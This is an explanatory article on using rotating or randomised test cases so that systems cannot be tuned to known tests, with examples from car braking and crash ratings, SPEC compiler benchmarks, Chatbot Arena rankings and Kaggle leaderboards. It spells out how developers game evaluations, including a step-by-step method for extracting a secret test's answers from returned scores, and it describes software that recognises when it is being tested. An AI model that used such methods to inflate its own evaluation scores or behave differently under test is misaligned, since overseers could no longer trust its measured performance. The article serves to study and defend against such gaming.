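# Rotating and randomised test scenarios: how to stop machine-learning systems being tuned to known test cases

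## What a test suite measures and why fixing it causes trouble

Testing a machine-learning system with rotating or randomised scenarios means repeatedly changing the test cases, or drawing them at random, instead of running the same published list every time. A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from patterns in data and not from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots and the software that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images. Nobody can check such a system in every situation it will meet, so the examiner picks a limited number of test cases, called the test suite, and treats the results as evidence of how the system will perform in other situations. If the suite never changes and developers know what is in it, they can adjust a system until it passes those cases, which raises its score even if it has not improved at anything else.

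The proposal is to put a technical committee in charge of the suite. The committee would publish the range of situations a system must handle, but pick the actual test cases at random after the developer submits the system. It would alter details of familiar cases, retire old ones on a schedule and write new ones in response to recent failures. It would also report, alongside the score, how well each system performs on cases its developers had never seen. Part of this is standard advice in software testing. ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, repeats the principle that testers must change their tests and test data regularly to find new defects. Testers use the term "pesticide paradox" for the way a test repeated unchanged eventually stops finding new defects, much as insects become resistant to a pesticide.

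### A test is a sample

Developers of machine-learning systems divide their data by purpose. The system learns from training data, which the EU's AI Act describes as data for "fitting its learnable parameters" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Developers use validation data to choose the settings that training does not fix. Test data come last, and the Act reserves them for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also defines test data as an independent dataset, used for an unbiased evaluation of the final, tuned model.

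Test cases should be independent of the system's development because testing is meant to measure generalisation, which is how well the system performs in situations that played no part in building it. A driving examiner watches a candidate on one roundabout to judge how they would handle others. If the candidate has practised every evening for a month on that roundabout and nowhere else, the examiner learns very little about how they would drive elsewhere.

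The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a system's performance on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance across all similar questions, of which the test contains only a few. A single score tends to conflate the two. The institute compared 22 large language models on three common tests and found that generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because the tests could have contained different questions. On one of the tests, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

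Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. Its score on those questions is exactly 80 per cent, but its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions has to be estimated. The standard error of that estimate is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, or √(0.8 × 0.2) / √100 = 0.04. The model's accuracy on similar questions is therefore probably within two standard errors of its score, between 72 and 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that the 100 questions resemble a random draw from the universe and that the developer did not tune the model to them in particular. If the developer did, the true figure may be far below 72 per cent, and no one could tell from the 100 answers.

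### From a described situation to a test case

A test scenario begins as a description in words. For example, the *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, describes the typical pedestrian accident as one at city speed in which the pedestrian crosses the vehicle's path. Engineers and lawyers can discuss that description, but no laboratory can run it as a test because it doesn't give an exact speed, a side of the road or a time of day.

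The next step replaces the words with quantities and gives each quantity a range. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car travels at 10 to 60 km/h. An adult walks out from the near side at 5 km/h or runs from the far side at 8 km/h. If nobody brakes, the two meet between 10 and 90 per cent of the way across the car's front. It can be day or night. This is a scenario, a type of situation with its parameters left open. A scenario can also include how often each value occurs in real traffic, or a condition that links two parameters, such as the one here between the pedestrian's speed and starting side.

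Finally, someone picks one value from each range. For example, the car travels at 40 km/h, the adult walks from the near side, they would meet at the middle of the bonnet, and it is daylight. Adding a pass criterion, such as the car stopping without touching the dummy, turns these values into a test case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) includes the inputs, steps, test platform and expected results in a test case.

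Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, described this progression from general to specific for self-driving cars, using functional, logical and concrete scenarios. They noted that only a concrete scenario converts directly into something a vehicle can run. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) treats the step from ranges to values as plain sampling, with the values drawn before the test begins. That step is therefore the natural place to introduce randomness, since an examiner can sample again later and get a different case from the same logical scenario.

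The declared domain is the published range of situations from which the examiner may draw. It may hold one scenario or several hundred, and even one scenario can contain many test cases. In whole numbers, the pedestrian scenario has 51 car speeds, 81 meeting points, two sides and two kinds of light. That makes 16,524 test cases, without varying the rain or the pedestrian's coat. With continuous values the number is infinite, and ISO notes that the probability of any single concrete scenario is then mathematically zero. No driver will meet the exact case from the test track, so a pass there is useful only if the car would also have passed the cases close to it.

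### A braking system tuned at four speeds

An invented example shows how that can fail. An approval authority publishes four speeds, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, at which a car must stop short of a stationary dummy. The car's brakes slow it by a = 8 metres per second every second. From a speed v it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking at least v/2a seconds before it would hit the dummy. Braking much earlier would be safe but would cause needless stops that annoy drivers, so the developer wants the car to brake as late as possible.

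A sound design would calculate the trigger time from the car's speed. This developer instead stores four trigger times, one for each published speed, each slightly longer than necessary. Between published speeds, the car uses the time stored for the next lower one.

| Speed (km/h) | On the published list | Braking needed (s before impact) | Braking starts (s before impact) | Speed at which the car hits the dummy |
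|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0.35 | 0.40 | stops in time |
| 25 | no | 0.43 | 0.40 | 7 km/h |
| 30 | yes | 0.52 | 0.57 | stops in time |
| 35 | no | 0.61 | 0.57 | 9 km/h |
| 40 | yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | stops in time |
| 45 | no | 0.78 | 0.75 | 9 km/h |
| 50 | yes | 0.87 | 0.92 | stops in time |

The car passes all four test cases, but it hits the dummy at about 70 per cent of speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The failures start roughly 3 km/h above each listed speed and continue until just short of the next. An examiner who picked a speed at random from that range would have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing the car fail.

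No competent engineer would build a four-line table like this one, but a learning system can end up behaving much like it without anyone intending it, if the team keeps changing the system, re-running the same four cases and keeping whichever version passes. Over-design means tuning a system to the listed cases so that it does better on them than elsewhere in the domain, and it can happen without dishonesty. The examiner can't detect it from the score, because a sound system would also have passed all four cases.

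Regulators have considered letting testers vary the test conditions. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed an amendment to UN Regulation 152, the international rule on emergency braking in light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2022), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the amendment would make clear that the testing service may use any other speed within the prescribed range. The service could also check that the car does not switch off its emergency braking, or unreasonably change its control strategy, in conditions outside the performance requirements.

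### What people do with the score

How much harm this does depends on the decision that follows. Researchers use tests to learn which of several methods works better, and ISO/IEC define a benchmark as a set of tests for comparing alternatives. Researchers mainly need the ranking, which stays the same if every team has inflated its score by about the same amount, so the inflation then does little damage. If the amounts differ, people lose months of work building on the wrong method, usually until someone tries it on other data. Public concern about this has grown all the same. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 the US standards institute announced a programme that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot see.

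A product rating informs buyers. Euro NCAP's rating is voluntary, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026), so a manufacturer with a poor result loses sales but can still sell the car. Tuning to the tests shifts those sales towards whichever company studied the protocol most closely. It also draws engineering effort to the listed speeds and away from other driving conditions, and a company that spreads its effort evenly may receive a worse rating. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Van Ratingen of Euro NCAP said of the programme's older tests, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations."

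An approval authority has to decide whether one particular system is good enough, not how it ranks against others, so an inflated score can turn a fail into a pass. From September 2029, new light vehicles in the United States must meet a federal standard on automatic emergency braking, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The text in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the collision warning to work at any forward speed above 10 and below 145 km/h. A car with the flaw in the table would break a rule of that kind even if it passed every listed test, and the people in danger would include pedestrians, who did not choose the car. A manufacturer also cannot sell a sound vehicle that fails because of an unusual draw of test cases, so manufacturers have good reason to care how an authority picks them.

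Developers also run their own tests just to find faults. They are supposed to adjust the system until it passes these tests, so a fixed list does no harm unless someone later presents the same list as evidence of safety.

### Why test-makers fixed the cases

Given all this, a fixed suite can look like an oversight. It has solid reasons behind it, and the first is repeatability. Menzel and colleagues ask for concrete values in the testing phase precisely so that others can reproduce a run. When a car fails, the manufacturer will want to see the failure again, and a second laboratory may have to confirm it. An engineer who has repaired the fault needs the identical case to check the repair. (A randomly drawn case can offer most of this if the examiner records every value, but only after the event.)

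Fairness is the second reason for fixing the tests, and in some places the law supports it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, restates that its standards must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". A short list of exact speeds meets the last condition with little room for argument. Every manufacturer faces the same cases and can rehearse them before committing to a design. A range of speeds can also be objective, as the American collision-warning rule shows, but one company may then be tested at 40 km/h and its rival at 45. The advance knowledge that makes a fixed test fair to manufacturers also lets them tune to it.

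Cost also limits testing. One of ITU's basic principles is that exhaustive testing is impossible, and even modest testing on a track is expensive because each run needs a car, a dummy, a crew and the right weather. New cases cost more than old ones because somebody has to design them, check that they are physically possible and confirm that different laboratories get the same result. Simulated runs are cheap, but somebody has to show that the simulator matches the road. Euro NCAP now collects manufacturers' own predictions for its whole grid of cases and has laboratories check a few at random.

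A fixed suite also lets a committee directly compare results from different years, such as 2020 and 2026. If the cases change, a lower score may mean a worse system or only a harder test, and telling which takes statistical work.

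## Over-design, and how it differs from contamination, overfitting and cheating

A developer has over-designed a system when knowledge of the test cases shaped it and the resulting advantage does not carry over to equivalent cases. Equivalent cases are other cases of about the same difficulty from the declared domain that the examiner could have listed but didn't. The invented braking system shows why the definition needs both parts.

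Suppose the developer's first version began braking 0.57 seconds before impact, whatever the speed. That is early enough to stop the car at speeds up to about 33 km/h, so it passes two of the four listed cases and hits the dummy at 40 and 50 km/h. The developer can fix these two failures in either of two ways.

| Version | Listed speeds passed | Share of all speeds from 20 to 50 km/h passed |
|---|---|---|
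| Original, one trigger time for every speed | 2 of 4 | 43% |
| Repaired with four stored trigger times | 4 of 4 | 30% |
| Repaired by calculating the trigger time from the speed | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Failures at 40 and 50 km/h on the published list prompted both repairs, but only the four stored times are over-design. They also made the car hit the dummy at 25 km/h, where the original version had stopped. The developer who calculated the trigger time used the list as a test should be used, to find a general fault and fix it everywhere.

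A better result on the listed cases does not prove tuning either, because it can happen by chance. The original version passes 50 per cent of the listed speeds and 43 per cent of the whole range, although nobody had tuned it to the list. Its one trigger time happened to suit two of the four listed speeds.

This can be put as a small formula. Let K be a system's score on the known cases and F its score on fresh cases of equal difficulty, so that K − F is the generalisation gap. Let K₀ and F₀ be the scores of the system that the same team would have built without knowing the cases. Then

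over-design = (K − F) − (K₀ − F₀).

If we use the original version as the uninformed design, the four stored times give (100 − 30) − (50 − 43) = 63 percentage points. The calculated trigger time gives −7, so there is no over-design. An examiner can measure K and F, but usually not K₀ and F₀, because nobody built the uninformed design. The examiner therefore needs other evidence that knowledge of the cases made the difference, such as results with a feature switched off, or results on a similar test that the developer had no reason to tune for.

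### Other ways to get a score that is too high

Contamination means that test cases or their answers are in the training data, whether or not anyone intended it or knows about it. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its operator passes conversations on to the companies whose unreleased models it tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined a large sample of these questions and found that 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January 2025. A company that trained on its December conversations would have included some of January's test questions in its training data without trying to. Contamination may improve a system's score a lot or not at all. It can't explain over-design in ordinary software, which has no training data.

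Adaptive overfitting can happen even when developers never see the test cases. Suppose a team is building software to detect tumours in X-rays. The team sends each version to a server, which tests it on secret images and returns only a percentage score. The team keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest. After 200 versions, the software includes some changes that were kept because they happened to suit those particular images.

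Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the system. For example, a company enters ten versions of a chatbot, or the same version ten times, and publishes only the highest score.

Test recognition is a system's ability to detect that it is being tested, whatever the test contains. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test.

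| Problem | What it depends on | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Over-design | Developers know the cases | Draw other cases from the same domain |
| Contamination | Cases or answers reach the training data | Use cases written after training ended |
| Adaptive overfitting | Developers see many scores on one test | Limit scored attempts and take the final score on unused cases |
| Selective reporting | Developers may withhold scores | Publish every score, or test the chosen version again |
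| Test recognition | Test conditions differ from ordinary use | Make the two alike and compare behaviour outside the test |

Each problem needs its own remedy. Keeping the cases secret does little against a team that can submit 200 versions, and drawing speeds at random would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software responded to the test conditions rather than to any one case. A system can also have several of these problems at once, so a committee that fixes one may see the score fall and wrongly conclude that it has fixed them all.

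Whether any of this is cheating depends on the rules and on what the developer told people. Accidental contamination isn't cheating, while over-design may be dishonest, permitted or even welcome to the examiner. These differences matter a great deal for penalties, but the score misleads a buyer by the same amount in each case.

### A compiler tuned to one program

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is an industry group that publishes tests of processor speed. Its CPU 2017 suites contain 43 benchmarks based on real programs, which SPEC supplies as source code. A company that wants a score must first use a compiler to turn this code into machine instructions. The score therefore depends on the compiler as well as the chip, and Intel makes both.

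In February 2024 SPEC added a note to well over 2,000 results from Intel processors, according to *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), an article on the server-review site ServeTheHome. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number above 2,600 and traced the results to versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler. The full ruling appears on one of the affected results, which SPEC (2023) had published for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server. SPEC found that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up a single benchmark, a program that converts XML documents into other formats, and judged the technique to have "narrow applicability". SPEC kept the old results in its database for historical reference but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation.

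The ruling matches the definition of over-design almost word for word, since both describe using knowledge of the case to gain a benefit that doesn't carry over to other cases. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 per cent. That score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so if the whole gain came from one of them, that one must have run about 1.09¹⁰, or 2.4, times as fast.

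A compiler optimisation can be removed, so this case also offers a rough view of the system without its tuning. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server using the older compiler with one that had a newer, faster Intel chip of nearly the same design and a compiler without the optimisation. The newer machine won on nine of the ten benchmarks and was clearly slower on the XML one. The servers came from different makers, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason for a faster chip to lose on just that program. The comparison cannot rule out that other programs benefited too, and readers have to trust SPEC's judgement on that point because the note includes no measurements on other programs.

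In its rules for the 2017 suites, SPEC (2020) required that an optimisation improve programs outside the suites. It acknowledged that a legitimate optimisation is sometimes hard to distinguish from one aimed only at the benchmarks. In May 2026 SPEC (2026) released new suites with 52 benchmarks and more detailed rules on this distinction. The new rules ban the "benchmark special", a technique so narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written code. The ban includes "magic numbers", which are constants chosen to suit the benchmark, like the four stored trigger times in the braking example.

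SPEC gives two objective tests. A technique is a benchmark special if it responds to SPEC's own file names or other identifying marks, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the technique depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It is not a benchmark special if it speeds up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75 per cent, based on the median of ten runs with the technique on and the median of ten with it off. When a technique meets both descriptions or neither, SPEC uses a list of indicators and its own judgement.

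This is a sensible way to check whether an advantage carries over, and a technical committee could borrow it, but the threshold is low. An optimisation that doubled the speed of a benchmark and made one other program 2 per cent faster would pass the second test. Unless someone could show that it failed the first, SPEC would have to allow it, even though nearly all of the gain was confined to the suite. SPEC's rule catches techniques with almost no wider use, but it doesn't measure how much of a score is over-design.

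Lopsided gains are not always suspicious, either. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* ran the 2026 suites with two versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler. The newer version made little difference on most of the integer benchmarks, but one that runs queries on encrypted data became almost 63 per cent faster on an Intel system, 90 per cent on an AMD one and 129 per cent on an Nvidia one. ServeTheHome could not find out which of the compiler's many changes was responsible. As in Intel's case, one benchmark gained far more than the others, but the newer compiler was available within days of the suites' release, which left little time to tune it to them. One could test for tuning by compiling other encryption programs with both versions and seeing whether they speed up too.

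### Cars strengthened on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests and rates cars in the United States, introduced a new frontal test in 2012. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with only 25 per cent of its width, on the driver's side, overlapping the barrier. The impact largely misses the structures that normally absorb a frontal crash. By 2016, thirteen carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating afterwards.

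For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and ran the same crash on the passenger's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | good | acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | good | acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | good | acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | good | marginal |
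| 2014 Subaru Forester | good | marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | good | poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Only these two vehicles looked different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier also went much further into them on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side where it couldn't be seen. A visual inspection would therefore have missed two of the four clear cases.

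The gaps in the other three vehicles' results might have appeared even if the carmakers had never heard of the test, so a gap alone does not prove over-design. IIHS thought the differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. Cars also naturally differ a little from one side to the other, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

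The evidence that the test shaped the car is stronger for the RAV4. IIHS also repeated its older frontal test, which has a 40 per cent overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide and face this older test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so carmakers have to strengthen both corners. Only IIHS ran the 25 per cent test, and it had always crashed the same side. The RAV4 was asymmetrical only in that test. Seven vehicles, with a single crash of each, are too few to show how common this was across the market, but coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the RAV4.

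Nobody cheated, because the rating was for driver protection and IIHS said so. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This counts as over-design only if the declared domain includes both front seats, as most buyers would probably assume. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. IIHS added a passenger-side test in October 2017 (IIHS, 2017).

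### Private tests on a public chatbot ranking

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can ask something new every day, which ought to make the site hard to over-design for. A statistical model turns their votes into scores by estimating each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. However, companies can enter unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see how they score, and decide which one to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta had on the site in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. They found ten from Google and none from university laboratories.

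To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the two results are statistically indistinguishable, since each score has a margin of error of around 20 points. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that may publish the higher score can still gain a better rank by chance. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

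The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company with many private versions and found gains of 50 points or more. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between the simulated versions arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning roughly 52 votes in 100, a trivial difference in quality, but it can still move a model several places where the ranking is crowded.

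Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. By April 2026 it had dropped the ten-version threshold. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model that the site tested before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and companies may still test several versions privately.

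All of this is selective reporting. Fresh questions would not help, because most of the questions are already fresh. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena's new votes remove the luck from the published score with less burden on the companies, but a company that tests 27 versions is still more likely to find one that voters like than a company that tests only one. Arena considers this a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well visitors' votes track quality.

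Singh and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to over-design. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from Arena conversations. Another language model then judged each copy's answers against a rival model's on 500 held-out Arena questions. The share of wins rose with the share of Arena material, from 23.5 to 42.7 to 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, the scores were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena material brought no benefit there. Arena replied that a fixed set of 500 questions with an automated judge is not the same as Arena. The researchers noted that rankings on this set agree closely with Arena's rankings.

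Even if the experiment transfers perfectly, it shows over-design only under one reading of the declared domain. The copies improved on unseen questions of the kind that Arena's visitors ask. If the domain is what those visitors ask and like, the copies learned the task. If the domain is general ability, which people often take the ranking to measure, the same gain is mostly over-design. MMLU is too different from a conversation to count as an equivalent case, so it can't settle which reading is right. A test-maker has to publish the domain before anyone can say whether a system is over-designed.

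Meta went further with Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Arena's statement that the version Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version to its site and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. People reading the ranking had seen a score for one model but could download a different one, a problem that more questions or votes would not have solved. Arena now requires a company that wants a model listed before release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical.

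### When tuning to the test does no harm

If a test contains every case in the declared domain, over-design is impossible, because there are no other cases on which the system could do worse. A child who has memorised all 144 products up to 12 × 12 knows the multiplication table. An incomplete test can also prevent over-design if its cases are close enough together. In the braking example, each stored trigger time has enough margin to cover almost 3 km/h above its listed speed. With sixteen listed speeds, 2 km/h apart, the same clumsy method and margins would therefore have produced a car that stops in time at every speed between 20 and 50 km/h.

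Some tests need far fewer cases, because the easiest way to pass them also helps elsewhere. A carmaker cannot program a steel frame to respond differently to each crash. If it strengthens the driver's front corner enough to survive a barrier at 40 mph, the corner will usually also do better against a tree at 35. Publishing the target for such tests helps, because engineers know years ahead what to aim for and every company works on the same known danger.

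The small-overlap test is good evidence for this, because carmakers knew it in detail and designed for it, and it very probably saved lives. When it began, about 10 per cent of the vehicles that IIHS tested earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one. By 2023 virtually all were rated good. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared these ratings with police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and the drivers' characteristics. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated ones were 12 per cent less likely to die, drivers of acceptable-rated ones 11 per cent and drivers of marginal-rated ones 5 per cent. The study is observational, and carmakers that did well on this test may have built safer cars in other ways too. But the researchers could not pick out small-overlap crashes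 in the data, so the benefit in those crashes is likely larger.

The argument no longer holds when helping the tested cases stops helping the others. The 12 per cent figure covers only drivers, because IIHS left passengers out of the study, so it doesn't show whether front-seat passengers were any safer. A test can also achieve its aim without addressing the harm that remains. Most models had long earned good ratings in the older 40 per cent test when IIHS found that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of vehicles with those ratings. Software lacks the protection that steel provides, because a compiler or a learning system can easily respond differently to each case, so passing a few cases is much weaker evidence about the neighbouring ones.

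IIHS could have prevented one-sided designs while keeping its target public. In 2012 it could have announced that it would toss a coin for each model to decide which front corner to crash. A carmaker that strengthened only the driver's side would then have faced an even chance of a bad rating. This would have made some passengers safer sooner, but it might have delayed protection for some drivers, because strengthening both sides takes longer. Zuby's reason for starting with the driver's side was speed, and many cars carry a driver but no passenger.

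## Why passing a known, fixed test proves little

Carmakers knew every detail of the small-overlap test, and it still made cars safer. The argument against relying on known tests has to account for this. It has three premises. First, a score is good evidence about untested cases only if the system was developed without knowledge of the tested ones. Second, for any list of cases, someone could build a system that passes them all and fails elsewhere. Third, building such a system can cost a developer less than building a good one. Each premise is open to serious objections, and in some situations an examiner does better to announce the test.

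### What an independent test guarantees

Suppose developers finish k systems, and only then does an examiner draw n test cases at random from the declared domain and run every system on them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one system's score lies more than ε away from its true accuracy. The chance that this happens to at least one of the k systems is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on rankings in machine-learning competitions, write the result as

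chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n).

If the examiner will accept a risk δ of being wrong, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 cases and a 5 per cent risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one system, 6.4 for 100 systems and 9.4 for a million. It grows this slowly because it depends on the number of systems only through a logarithm. By this calculation, an examiner could test every product on the market with the same 1,000 cases and still trust the scores.

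The formula holds only if nobody used information about the test cases to choose any of the systems. Once a developer changes the system in response to a score, the next version depends on the cases, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

### How feedback breaks the guarantee

An extreme example shows how much damage this can do. A secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the examiner set each correct answer by tossing a coin. There is nothing to learn, so every system has a true accuracy of 50 per cent on new questions of this kind. A developer who never looks at the questions can still get a high score in three steps:

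1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random and note the score of each.
2. Wherever a sheet scored below half, flip all its answers, which turns 49 per cent into 51.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the sheets now give.

A random sheet's score typically differs from 50 per cent by a little over one percentage point. After the flipping, the sheets average about 51.3 per cent correct. A majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the expected score with k sheets and n questions is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

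| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the majority vote | Highest score the formula allows for as many sheets fixed in advance (5% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 60% | 56.4% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 57.3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 58.0% |

The majority vote would still be right half the time on new questions, because the developer has learned only the answers to this test, without seeing them.

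Blum and Hardt's version discards the answer sheets that score below half instead of flipping them, and its advantage also grows with √(k/n). They simulated it under the scoring rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the public score drifted steadily away from the true one. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works if each score is accurate only to within 1/√n, or about three percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions. Kaggle published scores to five decimal places.

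*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes a related trick that worked in a real competition. Its author used only the returned scores to get a perfect result in the first stage of a contest on cervical cancer screening, and took fourth place out of 848. The organisers had meant that stage mainly to show contestants their progress. Kaggle normally picks winners using a separate set of cases that doesn't affect the public ranking, so the trick can raise a contestant's public rank but doesn't win a prize.

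Developers who don't submit random answers still select features by checking them against test data, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that this can have a similar effect. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a coin-toss label, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout set, the test cases kept back for scoring. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 that looked strongest, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier was more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets, but only 50 per cent accurate on fresh data. The holdout score was misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout set to guard against false patterns when choosing the measurements.

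### Two ways to ration what developers learn

One response is to forbid repeated testing, or to make developers commit to a plan beforehand. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers this too restrictive for how people work with data. He and his co-authors instead put an algorithm between the developer and the secret cases, so that the developer can test as often as before but learns less from each result.

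Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. The examiner chooses a threshold, say 4 points, and a budget, say ten. A developer who wants to know how good a system is gets an answer as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the system's score on the training data and its score on the secret holdout cases.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the training score. A system with 80 per cent in training and 78 on the holdout gets the answer 80.
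3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and takes one from the budget. A system with 86 per cent in training and 77 on the holdout gets an answer near 77, and nine such answers remain.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the examiner needs new cases.

Developers who have not overfitted learn only that their figure is about right. The coin-toss trick fails because a random answer sheet scores close to 50 per cent on both sets, so the developer gets back the training score, which contains no information about the secret answers. The noise prevents anyone from finding the exact threshold by trial and error. The proof borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person. If no single case can noticeably change the scores developers receive, they can't use those scores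 to tailor a system to individual cases.

When the simulated analyst worked through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 of the 10,000 measurements did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. According to Hardt, the number of times a holdout set can be used grows roughly with the square of its size. But the theorem in the paper guarantees answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence, over 1,000 queries and with a budget of ten, only if the holdout set has around 70 million cases. The bound is very conservative, and 10,000 cases were enough in the simulation. However, the simulation used looser settings than the proof requires, so an examiner who used them would be relying on experience, without the guarantee.

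An approval authority may not have the manufacturer's training data. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source, so the authority could use the manufacturer's own prediction. It would then confirm or correct that prediction, and each correction would use up part of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler and suits public rankings. It answers only when a developer has clearly improved:

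1. The ranking shows the developer's best score so far, say 70, and the organiser has fixed a step, say 1 point.
2. The developer submits a new version, and the Ladder scores it on the secret cases.
3. If the new score beats the old one by more than the step, the ranking shows it, rounded to the nearest step. A score of 71.4 appears as 71.
4. Otherwise nothing changes. A version that scored 70.6 and one that scored 40 both get the answer 70.

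This works because the formula for independent tests still applies. If the step is 5 points, a score can rise only about 20 times between zero and 100. Between rises the developer always receives the same answer, so they could have planned their next submissions beforehand. In principle, someone could therefore list, before the competition starts, every version the developer might submit under every possible sequence of answers. The list is enormous but finite, and the margin of error stays under control because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. In the coin-toss example, only about seven of 1,000 random sheets would beat all the sheets before them, so the developer would get about seven useful answers instead of 1,000.

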